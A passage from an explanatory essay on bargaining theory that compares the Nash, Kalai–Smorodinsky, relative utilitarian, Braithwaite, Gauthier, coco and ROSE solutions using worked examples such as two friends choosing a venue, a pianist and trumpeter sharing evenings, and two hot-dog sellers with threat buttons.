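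The example also weakens the case for monotonicity. At every tariff between 0 and 1, √t is larger than t, so the country's options have improved when measured in payoffs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.618, as the axiom requires, but the tariff it can charge falls. The two payoffs represent different preferences, so the rise does not mean that the country is better off. Chen and Maskin avoid this problem by applying monotonicity to technology, requiring bargainers to gain when technology improves. They also allow the solution to depend on more than payoffs.

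In the two-venue game, we cannot even tell whether caution is the cause. Suppose B is worth 1.5 to player 2 instead of 1, so that he is indifferent between B for certain and a 75% chance of S, with an evening apart otherwise. Under the Nash solution, the friends then go to B every time, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the chance of B rises from 55% to 71%. This seems reasonable if player 2 likes B almost as much as S. But if he just dislikes gambling, he loses evenings at his favourite venue because of a trait unrelated to the venues. His payoffs are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on payoffs can distinguish them.

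### Alternating offers

Another defence of the Nash solution doesn't rely on fairness axioms. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model that Rubinstein published in 1982, in which two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. They alternate in this way, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience.

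Any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game. If player 1 is committed to holding out for 90%, player 2 can do no better than to accept 10%. But if player 2 refused, player 1 might not want to keep holding out. Rubinstein therefore looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is worth following after every possible sequence of offers.

Let x be the proposer's share. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The current proposer has to offer exactly that much, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the proposer gets about 52.6%, and with δ = 0.99 about 50.3%.

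To show that there is no other subgame-perfect outcome, let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder will accept anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. A responder can get at least δm by refusing, so M is at most 1 − δm. Putting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ + δ²m, and therefore m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). The second inequality then gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since M is at least m, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

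The same reasoning works for frontiers that are not straight lines. In equilibrium, each player offers the other δ times what the other would get by proposing. Moving from player 1's proposal to player 2's therefore multiplies player 1's payoff by δ and player 2's by 1/δ, so the two proposals have the same Nash product. As δ approaches 1, the proposals converge. Two points on the frontier with equal products can only converge to the point where the product is highest, which is the Nash solution.

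If the friends in the two-venue game negotiate over the coin and each round of talk takes 10% off the value of the evening, player 1 would propose a 74% chance of B and player 2 would propose 60%. If each round takes off only 1%, they would propose about 67% and 66%, on either side of the Nash solution's 2/3. *Bargaining theory with applications* (Muthoo, 1999) sets out the conditions under which alternating offers and the Nash solution agree.

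In the model, each friend has a reason to accept the Nash solution even if they don't care about fairness, because they would gain nothing by holding out for more. This reason depends on the friends being able to make offers, so it doesn't apply when they must choose a venue without speaking.

The division also depends on the details of the negotiation. If the players discount delay at different rates ρ₁ and ρ₂, player 1's share of the pie approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂) as the rounds become short, so a player who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third. If each round instead costs each player a fixed amount, and player 1's cost is lower, she gets the whole pie when she makes the first offer, however small the difference in costs. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and have the same discount factor δ above 0.99, any division can be a subgame-perfect outcome.

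Unequal patience leads to a weighted Nash solution, which maximises (x₁ − d₁)^w (x₂ − d₂)^(1−w) for some weight w between 0 and 1. Kıbrıs notes that these weighted rules satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, and that the weights represent bargaining power. *Non-cooperative support for the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution* (Predtetchinski, Britz and Herings, 2010) provides a strategic basis for these rules.

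In the two-venue game, weight w gives payoffs of (8w, 8(1 − w)/3) for w between 1/4 and 5/8. At w = 1/4 the friends always go to S, and at w = 5/8 they always go to B. Every coin, however biased, is therefore the weighted Nash solution for some division of bargaining power, so we can't use the formula to choose a coin until we have measured that power. If the power comes from patience, w = 1/4 means that player 1 is three times as impatient as player 2, which may explain why she gives way but does not justify making her do so.

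The alternating-offers model also matters for choosing the disagreement point. Suppose player 2 can leave and take an outside option just after refusing an offer. Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found in 1988 that the option makes no difference if it is worth less than what he would get by continuing to bargain. If it is worth more, player 1 only has to match it. With patient players and a pie of size 1, player 2 gets about half if his outside option is worth 0.3, but the Nash formula would give him 0.65 if 0.3 were used as his disagreement payoff.

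The same applies to the friends' maximin payoffs of 10/7 and 2/3, which are both well below what the friends get at the Nash solution. A threat to walk away and take them would not be credible. That is a reason to keep the disagreement point at (0, 0), which puts the chance of B at 2/3. Measuring gains from the maximin payoffs would put it at 4/7. The result depends on timing, however. Shaked found that if a player can leave after the other refuses an offer, there are several equilibria, and threats to leave work in some of them.

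Binmore and colleagues themselves say that their theory has little to do with what a just agreement would be. Hervé Moulin designed a procedure in 1984 whose equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the Nash solution is not the only rule with a procedure behind it. Alternating offers are closer to how people haggle, and this matters for prediction but does not make the result fairer.

### Relative utilitarianism

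*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) argues against both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. In its opening example, an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Both solutions recommend a fair coin toss over giving the item directly to either person. But under expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes, so it cannot be better than all of them. An arbitrator who strictly prefers the coin toss therefore violates the theory.

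Peitler's central axiom requires that an outcome chosen without lotteries still be among the best choices when lotteries become available. The Nash solution violates this axiom in the two-venue game. It selects B when there is no coin to toss, but once there is one, it selects a mixture of B and S, and B for certain is no longer among the best choices.

His alternative, relative utilitarianism, divides each player's gain by their largest possible gain and maximises the sum of the two fractions. In the two-venue game, B scores 5/5 + 1/2 = 1.5 and S scores 2/5 + 2/2 = 1.4, so the friends always go to B. Changing the units of a player's payoffs doesn't change this solution. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by four moved the ordinary utilitarian solution from B to S, but the relative utilitarian solution stays at B.

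The proof for two players starts with a game in which the best outcomes are (1, x) and (x, 1), and lotteries are unavailable. Symmetry requires only that if one of these is acceptable, so is the other. Both must remain acceptable when lotteries become available, and a further axiom makes every mixture of them acceptable too. These mixtures form a line on which the payoffs add up to 1 + x. For any other game in which both players' best payoff is 1, some value of x makes this line touch the feasible set without cutting through it. A weak form of independence, which applies only when removing options leaves both players' best payoffs unchanged, then selects the points where they touch, which are the points with the greatest sum of payoffs.

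Peitler acknowledges that his central axiom has no force if lotteries are always available, as both Nash and Kalai and Smorodinsky assumed. It therefore counts only against versions of their rules that also cover games without lotteries. The broader argument is that a fair arbitrator should have preferences like those of a rational individual. Someone who favors tossing a coin can object that the toss gives both people a chance.

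Peitler replies that people may value a public coin toss because they like being treated equally, in which case their payoffs should already include that benefit. To exclude the benefit, he suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. A coin can also break a tie or restrain a biased arbitrator, and neither use conflicts with his theory. He adds that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. But those arbitrators mostly decide who is right under a contract, not how to share a gain to which neither side has a prior claim.

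The reply is less persuasive for two friends who meet every week. They are two decision-makers, and each can be rational while accepting a compromise that no individual would choose for themselves. Taking turns also gives player 2 actual evenings at S rather than just a chance of one.

Relative utilitarianism is also as abrupt as risk dominance. The friends switch from always going to S to always going to B once B is worth more than 4 to player 1, even though they could use a coin to mix the two. The rule can also hurt a player whose options improve. Suppose a third venue worth (10, 0) opens. Player 1's largest possible gain doubles, so B now scores 5/10 + 1/2 = 1, the new venue also scores 1, and S scores 2/10 + 2/2 = 1.2. The friends switch from B to S, so the opening lowers player 1's payoff from 5 to 2, even though the new venue is the one she likes most.

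## The pianist and the trumpeter: sharing evenings when threats differ

When the two friends fail to agree, they spend an evening apart, and neither can make that outcome worse for the other, but neighbours who hear each other through a wall can. In December 1954 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave his inaugural lecture at Cambridge about two such neighbours, a classical pianist called Luke and a jazz trumpeter called Matthew. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) worked out how an arbitrator should divide their evenings.

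Each evening, each man either plays or keeps quiet. Neither can pay the other to stop, so they can trade only evenings. Braithwaite described their preferences as ratios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, in 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa turned these ratios into the following payoffs.

| Outcome | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
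| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Both men most want to play alone. Luke least wants them to play at the same time, while Matthew least wants silence.

If Luke plays alone on a fraction z of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, their average payoffs are (1/2 + z/2, 1 − 7z/9). Any such schedule is self-enforcing, because each man would lose by playing on the other's evenings, so they only have to choose z.

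With these payoffs, Braithwaite's method, described below, gives Luke 17 evenings out of every 43 and Matthew 26. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf 2018) instead prints the split as 16 to 27.

### A common unit for noise and music

The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1958), in a review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite built on a scheme of Raiffa's. The arbitrator subtracts Matthew's payoff from Luke's in each outcome to get Luke's relative advantage. The arbitrator then imagines a contest in which Luke tries to maximize this number and Matthew tries to minimize it, and recommends the point on the Pareto frontier that gives Luke the same relative advantage as the contest would.

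The subtraction makes sense only if both payoffs are in the same unit. Braithwaite derived a common unit by comparing two strategies for each player. A prudential strategy guarantees a player's maximin payoff. Luke's is to play on a randomly chosen quarter of evenings, which guarantees him 3/8, and Matthew's is to play on a randomly chosen fifth, which guarantees him 1/5. A counter-prudential strategy prevents the other player from getting more than their maximin payoff. Luke does this by playing on 90% of evenings, and Matthew by playing on 62.5%.

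Braithwaite assumed that the two men would benefit equally by switching from their prudential to their counter-prudential strategy while the other stayed prudential. The switch raises Luke's payoff by about 0.368 and Matthew's by about 0.307. Multiplying Luke's payoffs by 30 and Matthew's by 36 makes both gains about 11 and turns the payoffs into whole numbers.

| Outcome | Luke | Matthew | Luke's relative advantage |
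|---|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Matthew plays alone | 15 | 36 | −21 |
| Neither plays | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both play | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Luke raises his relative advantage by 17 if he plays instead of keeping quiet, from 5 to 22 if Matthew is quiet and from −21 to −4 if Matthew plays. Matthew lowers Luke's relative advantage by 26 if he plays, whatever Luke does. Both men therefore play in the imagined contest, and Luke's relative advantage is −4.

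On the frontier, Luke's relative advantage runs from −21 if Matthew has every evening to 22 if Luke does, a range of 43. The value −4 is 17 above the minimum, so Luke gets 17 evenings in 43 and Matthew gets 26. Their shares are in the same ratio as the amounts by which each man can shift the advantage by playing.

Matthew does better because a breakdown hurts him less. Suppose the landlord banned all music until the two men agreed. A breakdown would then mean silence, where Luke's relative advantage is 5, or 26 steps up from the bottom. The same method would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, even though neither man's tastes have changed.

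Suppes admired the attempt but doubted the common unit. Braithwaite had defended this unit mainly by a geometrical argument about a parabola, and Suppes thought the two bachelors would hardly accept an arbitrator's advice for such a reason. He wanted a derivation from simple principles that did not just assume the unit. The choice of unit also changes the division. If we use the first table's scale instead, on which each man's worst outcome is 0 and his best is 1, the division that gives both the same gain over a breakdown leaves Luke with 7 evenings in 23, or 30% instead of 40%.

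### Choosing a threat

Nash extended his theory in 1953 to games in which the players can make threats, and his version needs no common unit. Each player first announces what he will do if they fail to agree, and is then bound to do it. The two threats fix the disagreement point, and the Nash solution divides the gains over that point. Both players know this in advance, so each chooses his threat for its effect on the final division.

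The table shows the share of evenings that Luke would get under the Nash solution for each pair of threats he and Matthew could make.

| | Matthew threatens silence | Matthew threatens to play |
|---|---|---|
| Luke threatens silence | 31% | 0% |
| Luke threatens to play | 100% | 7% |

Luke and Matthew each do better by threatening to play, whatever the other threatens. Mixed threats, such as playing half the time, help neither of them. The disagreement point is therefore (0, 1/9), and the Nash product is (1/2 + z/2)(8/9 − 7z/9). This peaks at z = 1/14, so Luke gets one evening a fortnight.

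Luke's share is so small because he gains a lot from any agreement. He would gain 1/2 even if Matthew played every evening, whereas Matthew would gain only 1/9 if Luke did. The Nash solution balances percentage changes in the two men's gains. Since Luke's gain is large even with no evenings, extra evenings soon add a smaller percentage to it than they take from Matthew's.

A player would get more evenings if he were less bothered by both men playing at once. If Luke minded this no more than silence, he would get 24% of the evenings. If Matthew minded it so little that he liked playing over the piano as much as listening to it, Luke would get none.

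Nash's solution and Braithwaite's are similar in form, though Nash's gives Luke 7% of the evenings and Braithwaite's gives him 40%. Both give the men equal gains over the outcome in which both play, but they use different exchange rates to compare those gains. Braithwaite counts one unit of Luke's payoff in the first table as 5/6 of a unit of Matthew's. The Nash solution counts it as 14/9, because each evening that passes to Luke gives him 1/2 and costs Matthew 7/9. The higher the rate, the more Luke's gain from any agreement counts, and the fewer evenings he needs to match Matthew's gain. Like the factor of three in the two-venue game, the rate of 14/9 reflects the slope of the frontier, not how much either man enjoys his evening.

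The assumption that threats are binding is also a strong one. If talks fail and Matthew plays, Luke gets 0 by carrying out his threat and 1/2 by keeping quiet. If Luke plays, Matthew gets 1/9 by playing over him and 2/9 by listening. Without some way to bind themselves, both would be tempted to back down, though Luke would be giving up much more by standing firm.

In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) formalise a suggestion Nash made about how to select an equilibrium in his two-stage game, then apply similar reasoning to repeated games in which the players can sign contracts. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's single encounter. The repeated model suits neighbours who will hear each other again tomorrow, provided they can make a contract.

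### The divisions side by side

The disagreement point could instead be the pair of maximin payoffs, (3/8, 1/5). Luke and Matthew can get these without binding threats, because they are also the average payoffs in the equilibrium where both randomise. In that equilibrium Luke plays on 90% of evenings and Matthew on 62.5%, so they play over each other more than half the time.

| Rule | Disagreement point | Luke's share of evenings | Average payoffs (Luke, Matthew) |
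|---|---|---|---|
| Equal evenings | None needed | 50% | (0.75, 0.61) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Maximin | 45% | (0.73, 0.65) |
| Braithwaite | Both play | 40% | (0.70, 0.69) |
| Nash solution | Maximin | 39% | (0.69, 0.70) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Both play | 36% | (0.68, 0.72) |
| Equal gains on the 0-to-1 scale | Both play | 30% | (0.65, 0.76) |
| Nash solution with chosen threats | Both play | 7% | (0.54, 0.94) |

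Every rule except equal evenings favours Matthew even when the disagreement point is the maximin pair, so threats are not his only advantage. When an evening passes from Matthew to Luke, Matthew loses more than Luke gains on the 0-to-1 scale, because Luke likes an evening of only the trumpet more than Matthew likes an evening of only the piano. Relative utilitarianism, the rule from Peitler's paper, depends only on this trade-off and gives Matthew every evening.

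Threats matter far more under the Nash solution than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When the disagreement point is the outcome in which both play instead of the maximin payoffs, Luke's share falls by 32 percentage points under the Nash solution and by 9 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An arbitrator who wants to limit the effect of threats without ignoring the disagreement point has some reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here.

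### Should a readiness to make noise earn evenings?

The obvious complaint is that Matthew gets more evenings because he is better at enduring a row. The political philosopher John Rawls rejected this principle of division, which he labelled "To persons according to their threat advantage". Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes his view that a fair agreement between free and equal people must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

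Rawls's objection also applies to Luke and Matthew, even though he was writing about the basic terms of a society, where people start with unequal wealth and political power, and they differ only in how much noise bothers them. Luke's sensitivity to noise seems a poor reason for him to play less and, if anything, a reason to protect him from noise.

A more radical objection is that the arbitrator should divide opportunities to play undisturbed, not payoffs, and let each man use his evenings as he likes. An equal split of the evenings then looks like the natural answer, and nobody has to measure Luke's dislike of trumpets. It is also efficient here, because every division of the evenings lies on the frontier. But it ignores how much each man wants to play. If Luke wanted to play only on Sundays, it would be strange to give him half the week at Matthew's expense.

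Some philosophers objected to the arithmetic. Lucas (1959), in *Moralists and Gamesmen*, contrasts Braithwaite with Aristotle, whose account of just distribution could be used to judge a share too large or too small but not to calculate its exact size. When Suppes described the musicians to one philosopher, the philosopher laughed and said, "Whoever heard of such absurd computations." Suppes thought the same sums would have seemed less absurd in a dispute between a union and a corporation. He is right that the triviality of the example doesn't count against the method. A more serious problem is that the result can be anything from 7% to 50%, depending on choices that the payoffs don't determine.

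Defenders of threat advantage argue that arbitration replaces a fight, so the stronger party will reject a recommendation that ignores how the fight would go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that failing to agree is less bad for Matthew, so he can use the prospect of disagreement to press for better terms.

Matthew has such an advantage even if the two men don't communicate. He does better by playing unless he is at least 90% sure that Luke will play. Luke does better by keeping quiet if he thinks the chance that Matthew will play is above 62.5%. Risk dominance compares equilibria by the product of what each player would lose by deviating. That product is 1/2 when Matthew plays alone and about 0.09 when Luke does, so risk dominance strongly favours the equilibrium in which Matthew plays alone.

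But Matthew would not necessarily reject equal evenings. They give him 0.61, while a breakdown gives him 0.11 if both men play and 0.20 if he uses his maximin strategy. Every division of the evenings, even one in which Luke plays every night, gives both men more than their maximin payoffs. If Matthew refuses a fair offer, he must be hoping that Luke will give way, and he loses that hope if both men expect the arbitrator's recommendation to stand. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest when the arbitrator has little authority, because the two men will then keep haggling after the recommendation.

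If they do go on haggling, the result depends on what happens in the meantime. In the alternating-offers model, patient players end up close to the Nash solution, measured from what they get while they argue. If both men play during the talks, Luke can expect about 7% of the evenings. If the landlord enforces silence until they settle, he can expect about 31%. If Luke stops playing while they talk, Matthew already has every evening and no reason to settle. So bargaining power depends partly on who has the right to play before there is an agreement, and someone has to decide that before bargaining theory can be applied.

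Vanderschraaf studies what people might learn to do rather than what an arbitrator should recommend. In his simulations of repeated bargaining, agents can learn many different conventions for the same problem. He concludes that equal shares and equal payoff gains can both become salient, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two differ. This suggests that the disagreement point can influence customs even without explicit threats, though a custom can survive without being fair to Luke.

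### Gauthier's concessions and his baseline

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove coercion from the bargaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) aims to show which principles rational people would agree on and why they would keep to them.

Under his rule, minimax relative concession, each person first claims the most they could get from an agreement. A person's relative concession is the fraction of that possible gain which they give up, and the rule makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. If gains are measured from the outcome in which both play, Luke and Matthew each start by claiming every evening. When Luke has 4 evenings in 11, each gives up 7/22 (about 32%) of his possible gain. Any other division would make one of them concede more.

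This is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, since two players who give up the same fraction of their possible gain also keep the same fraction. (The encyclopedia's notes print the shares as 4/14 and 7/14, which do not add up to 1.) Braybrooke (1982), in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, describes the two principles as mirror images, but adds that the equality of the shares rests on more assumptions than Gauthier first thought. In the article's subtitle, Braybrooke also asks whether the social inequalities that the theory takes as fixed are acceptable, which is a concern because a rule based on maximum claims favours whoever can claim more.

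With three or more people, Gauthier's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can differ. Vanderschraaf notes that Gauthier later preferred a closely related principle, maximin proportionate gain, which makes the smallest fraction that anyone keeps as large as possible. According to the encyclopedia, this principle has a drawback in larger groups. If three musicians used it to divide the week and two of them then reapplied it to their combined evenings, those two might get a different division, which would not happen with the Nash solution.

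None of this deals with threats, because the formula can be applied to any baseline. Gauthier dealt with them by restricting the baseline. He adapted a proviso from John Locke that forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been without the interaction. Gains made in that way do not count when bargaining starts. He argued that victims of coercion have no reason to keep an agreement based on it once the coercion stops. If masters offer to put away their whips in return for willing service, the slaves have every reason to accept and then stop serving.

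Applying the proviso to the musicians takes some judgement. Matthew doesn't wrong Luke just by enjoying his trumpet, even if Luke would rather not hear it. But if Matthew joins in when Luke is already playing, he lowers his own payoff, so his only reason to do so is to put pressure on Luke. The proviso seems to rule out using the trumpet this way, and Luke using the piano in the same way. Minimax relative concession then gives Luke about 44% of the evenings if the baseline is silence, and about 45% if it is the maximin payoffs. Both shares are well above the 36% he gets when the baseline is the two men playing at once.

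The main objection is that Gauthier set out to derive morality from rational self-interest, and a self-interested Matthew has no reason to accept the proviso, since he would get more evenings if bargaining started from both men playing at once. If he should give up that advantage because using it is unfair, then Gauthier has assumed some of the morality he meant to derive.

Gauthier replies that a bargain the weaker party will abandon is worth little to the stronger one. This works for the masters, who give up their means of coercion as part of the deal, but Matthew keeps his trumpet. Even if Luke gets only one evening a fortnight, he does better by keeping quiet on the other thirteen, because playing at the same time as Matthew would get him 0.

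## Two hot-dog sellers: side payments and the price of a threat

Luke and Matthew could trade only evenings. If players can also pay each other, one can accept a worse outcome in return for money. Players have transferable utility if each values every extra dollar the same amount, however many they already have. Payoffs then have a natural common unit, the dollar.

Side payments would settle much of the argument in the two-venue game. If the payoffs are in dollars, the friends should go to B, where the total is $6 instead of $4, and player 1 can pay player 2 $2, which leaves each with $3. They can use the greatest total to choose the venue and equal gains to set the payment, so the two principles no longer conflict. But the payment still depends on what would happen without an agreement, so each player has a reason to make disagreement worse for the other.

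### Splitting the game in two

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates its solution with two hot-dog sellers. Bob and Alice each choose between the beach, which has 100 customers, and the airport, which has 50. (The original example has 40 at the airport, but 50 gives rounder numbers.) If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Bob makes $1 per customer and Alice makes $2.

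Any pair of payoffs is the sum of a shared part and an opposed part. The shared part gives each player the average of the two payoffs. The opposed part gives one player half the difference between the payoffs and takes the same amount from the other.

| Where they sell | Bob's income | Alice's income | Shared part, each | Opposed part (Bob, Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the beach | 50 | 100 | 75 | (−25, 25) |
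| Bob at the beach, Alice at the airport | 100 | 100 | 100 | (0, 0) |
| Bob at the airport, Alice at the beach | 50 | 200 | 125 | (−75, 75) |
| Both at the airport | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | (−12.5, 12.5) |

In the shared part, both players want the same thing, so they choose the largest payoff, 125. In the opposed part, each wants to do as well as possible against the other. Bob does better at the beach wherever Alice goes, and Alice then does better there too, so Bob gets −25 and Alice gets 25.

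Adding the two results gives the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, of 100 for Bob and 150 for Alice. To reach these totals, Bob goes to the airport and earns 50, while Alice goes to the beach, earns 200 and pays him 50. They never play the competitive part of the game, which is used only to determine the payment.

The answer is the same if the disagreement point is the outcome where both sellers go to the beach. They would earn 50 and 100 there, and the best plan raises their total from 150 to 250, so an equal split of the increase gives each seller 50 more. Braithwaite's arbitrator used a similar contest for relative advantage, but had to construct a common unit for noise and music.

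Side payments also remove the differences between several of the earlier rules. Each dollar one seller gives up goes to the other, so the frontier is a straight line, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split the gain from agreement equally. If T is the greatest total and the sellers would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, the first gets (T + d₁ − d₂)/2. When the sellers can choose their threats, as in Nash's 1953 theory, the first therefore tries to maximise d₁ − d₂ and the second tries to minimise it, which is the contest in the opposed part.

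Without side payments, the sellers could only toss a coin to decide who gets the beach. If the disagreement point is both of them selling there, the Nash solution is a fair coin, which gives Bob 75 and Alice 150 on average. Side payments add 25 to their total, all of which goes to Bob.

The coco value also selects between equilibria. A seller who leaves a shared beach for an empty airport neither gains nor loses, so every pair of locations except both at the airport is an equilibrium. Contracts alone do not settle which one to choose. Kalai and Kalai note that games with contracts and voluntary commitments have large sets of equilibria, and they argue that game theorists should recommend one as a focal point.

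### The properties behind the value

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule with these properties:

- Efficiency: the players get the greatest possible total.
- Shift invariance: if a player receives an extra fixed sum in every outcome, that player's value rises by the same sum.
- Payoff dominance: a player who gets more than the other in every outcome has a value at least as high.
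- Invariance to redundant strategies: adding or removing an option that duplicates a mixture of other options changes nothing.
- Monotonicity in actions: losing an option never raises a player's value.
- Monotonicity in information: losing information never raises a player's value.

The first five properties are enough to determine the coco value when both players know all the payoffs. To prove this for the hot-dog game, we subtract 100 from all of Bob's payoffs and 150 from all of Alice's, which makes the coco value (0, 0). By shift invariance, we then only need to show that any rule with these five properties gives (0, 0) in the new game.

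Suppose Alice has an extra option that gives both sellers 0 wherever Bob goes. The greatest total is still 0, and Alice can't lose from having the option, so Bob can't gain from it. Removing Bob's option of going to the airport can't raise his value either. He now gets −50 if Alice goes to the beach and 0 otherwise. She gets −50 at either location and 0 from her new option.

Bob never does worse than Alice in this reduced game, so by payoff dominance his value is at least as high as hers. (The property requires him to do strictly better, but we can raise his payoffs by a tiny amount and use shift invariance again.) The values add up to 0, so his is at least 0. Neither change could have raised his value, so it was at least 0 before them, or at least 100 in the original units. The same argument with the roles swapped gives Alice at least 150. They have only 250 to share, so Bob gets exactly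 100 and Alice exactly 150.

Another of Kalai and Kalai's examples shows the value of information. The airport has 40 customers, and the beach has 200 if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy, with equal probability. If neither seller knows the weather, the coco value is 95 for Bob and 145 for Alice. If only Bob knows, it is 115 for him and still 145 for her. He tells her the weather, and on cloudy days he goes to the empty beach so that she has the airport to herself. His information raises their total by 20, all of which goes to him.

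Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, acknowledge that the solution requires risk-neutral players and binding agreements with side payments. Players also need to agree on what a payment is worth to each of them. In the comments on *What should superrational players do in asymmetric games*, a reader points out that a player could lie about this by claiming to enjoy money from others less than money they earned.

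### A button that destroys income

Now suppose Bob has a button that destroys $100 of Alice's income. Pressing it costs him nothing and does him no good.

The best plan is still for Bob to sell at the airport and Alice at the beach, with the button unpressed. But in the opposed part, both sellers are at the beach and Bob now presses the button. He earns 50 and Alice earns nothing, so his half of the difference rises from −25 to 25. The coco value becomes 150 for Bob and 100 for Alice. Although Bob never presses the button under the best plan, Alice now pays him 100 a day instead of 50.

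Bob gains 50 cents for every dollar of harm he could do to Alice at no cost to himself. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the forum author Diffractor gives the example of an option that one player does not care about and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The first player can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor objects that the rule therefore encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt each other, if only to improve their negotiating position.

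Suppose Alice can get a similar button to use against Bob, and each button costs 30 a day. If only one seller buys a button, that seller gains 50 from the other and is 20 better off after paying for the button. If both buy one, the threats cancel out, Alice's payment returns to 50, and each seller is 30 worse off than if neither had a button. Buying gains a seller 20 whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The coco value is efficient once the sellers' options are fixed, but it can lead them to waste money on acquiring options.

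Diffractor blames monotonicity in actions and illustrates the problem with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A sensible opponent swerves if the other car cannot turn, through no fault of its driver, but could reasonably demand that a driver who can turn sometimes swerve too. Being able to turn then makes the driver worse off, which monotonicity in actions rules out. Similarly, Alice might pay a lot to stop a machine from accidentally destroying her income, but that doesn't mean she should pay Bob as much when he can choose not to press his button.

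As one remedy, Diffractor considers requiring the fallback to be an equilibrium, possibly one that uses a shared coin. The players then split the gain over this fallback equally. Because the fallback is an equilibrium, each player would be willing to carry out their part if talks failed, so neither could choose an action only because the other hates it.

This remedy doesn't fully work even for the hot-dog sellers. Without the button, Bob could end up with anything from 50 to 125, depending on which equilibrium the players use as the fallback, so they still have to choose between equilibria, as Diffractor acknowledges. If pressing the button costs Bob nothing, some equilibria still include pressing it, although a cost of one cent would eliminate them.

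A commenter also objected that a player who can choose any policy in advance may do best to commit to going straight in chicken, so it would be a mistake to dismiss such threats as insincere. The commenter added that basing the fallback on an equilibrium gives players a reason to change their own preferences before they bargain.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It keeps efficiency, shift invariance and invariance to redundant strategies, and guarantees each player at least their maximin payoff. Small changes in the payoffs must cause only small changes in the value. ROSE also adds threat resistance, which requires the value to stay the same when players are given buttons that let them destroy each other's payoffs without reducing their own.

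For two players, the ROSE value is the average of the results when each player has the initiative. The player with the initiative commits to an action. The other player would respond with whatever is best for themselves, so the first player offers them just enough to choose the response with the greatest total payoff instead. The other player then makes a counter-offer. They guarantee the first player as much as the original offer would have left them, propose the best plan overall, and keep the rest.

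Suppose Bob has the initiative and commits to the beach. Alice can make 100 on her own at either location. If she goes to the airport, their total is 200, so he can claim 100 and leave her with the 100 she could have made anyway. Alice then counters with the best plan, which totals 250. Bob goes to the airport, she pays him enough to bring his income to 100, and she keeps 150.

If Alice has the initiative, she commits to the beach. Bob can make 50 at either location, so a tiny payment is enough to send him to the airport. He gets 50 and she gets 200. Averaging the two cases gives Bob 75 and Alice 175, so she pays him 25.

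| Rule | Bob has no button | Bob has the button |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value (Bob, Alice) | (100, 150) | (150, 100) |
| ROSE value (Bob, Alice) | (75, 175) | (75, 175) |

The button makes no difference. If Bob commits to the beach and presses it, the best total falls from 200 to 100 and the amount Alice could make on her own falls from 100 to 0. Both fall by 100, so Bob can still claim only the difference between them, 100. When Alice has the initiative, the amount Bob could make on his own is still 50, because pressing the button doesn't earn him anything.

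The requirement about small changes rules out a simpler method, which takes whatever Bob would do for his own benefit as the fallback and splits the gain from there equally. Suppose Alice can't leave the beach. If the airport has 49 customers, Bob's fallback is to go to the beach, and an equal split would leave him with 99.50. If it has 51, he would go to the airport anyway, so there would be no gain to split and he would get only 51. The ROSE value gives him his own best income in both cases, 50 in the first and 51 in the second.

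This version of the game also shows how strong a requirement threat resistance is. If the airport again has 50 customers and Bob can only go there, he gets 50 and Alice gets 200, and neither has to accept less. If Bob is then given the button, the solution under threat resistance is still (50, 200). But pressing it would give him 50 and Alice 100, the same payoffs as if he had joined her at the beach. So under any rule where the button doesn't change the solution, his option of selling at the beach can't change it either.

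The coco value would give Bob 100 in that game, because he could take half of Alice's customers. According to *What should superrational players do in asymmetric games*, Alice has to compensate him for this credible threat. But he has as much right to sell at the beach as she does, so it is not clear that selling there should count as a threat. A rule based only on payoffs cannot distinguish competition from sabotage.

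### Conditional threats and honest bakers

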